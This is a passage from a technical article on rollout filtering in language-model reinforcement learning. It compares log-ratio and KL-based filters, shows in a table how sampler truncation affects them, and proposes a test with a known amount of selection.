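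Some systems save computation with a test based on the sampled tokens. They average the log ratios over a rollout and discard the rollout if the result is too far from zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 applies a one-sided version to rollouts with below-average rewards, separately from its sampling mask. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) averages the absolute log ratios instead, because a ratio of 10 at one token and 0.1 at another cancel out in a signed average. On four mathematics tests with Qwen3.5-9B, this rule averaged 70.4%, compared with 67.3% for a two-sided version of the signed average, 66.9% for Trust Region Masking and 64.1% with no rollout mask. An exact KL was thus not the best filter in this comparison, although each method's result also depends on its threshold.

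Truncation would affect all these filters if the inference engine reported the truncated sampler's probabilities and the trainer used the full vocabulary. The table shows their values for two identical models before any update, with thresholds from the two papers.

| Filter | Threshold | Kept mass 0.99 | Kept mass 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest per-token KL | 0.05 nats | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Average per-token KL | 0.001 nats | 0.010 | 0.051 |
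| Signed average, as a ratio | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.053 |
| Absolute average, as a ratio | 1.02 | 1.010 | 1.053 |

At a constant kept mass of 0.95, all four filters would reject every rollout, and at 0.99, two still would. A shared mask returns the ratios to 1 and all other values to zero.

### No test against known selection bits

None of these experiments compares a bounded substitute with a known number of selection bits. Meister et al. and Pimentel et al. compare divergences with ratings of text quality. The reinforcement learning papers report benchmark scores and training stability, and nobody knows the correct amount of selection in advance of a training run.

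A direct test would be easy to build by filtering a nucleus sampler's outputs with a check that one in 1,024 passes. The KL divergence of the filtered policy from the sampler would then be 10 bits. Replacing a known share of the filtered outputs with ones sampled without truncation would show how each substitute responds to probability mass outside the sampler's support when the amount of selection is known.
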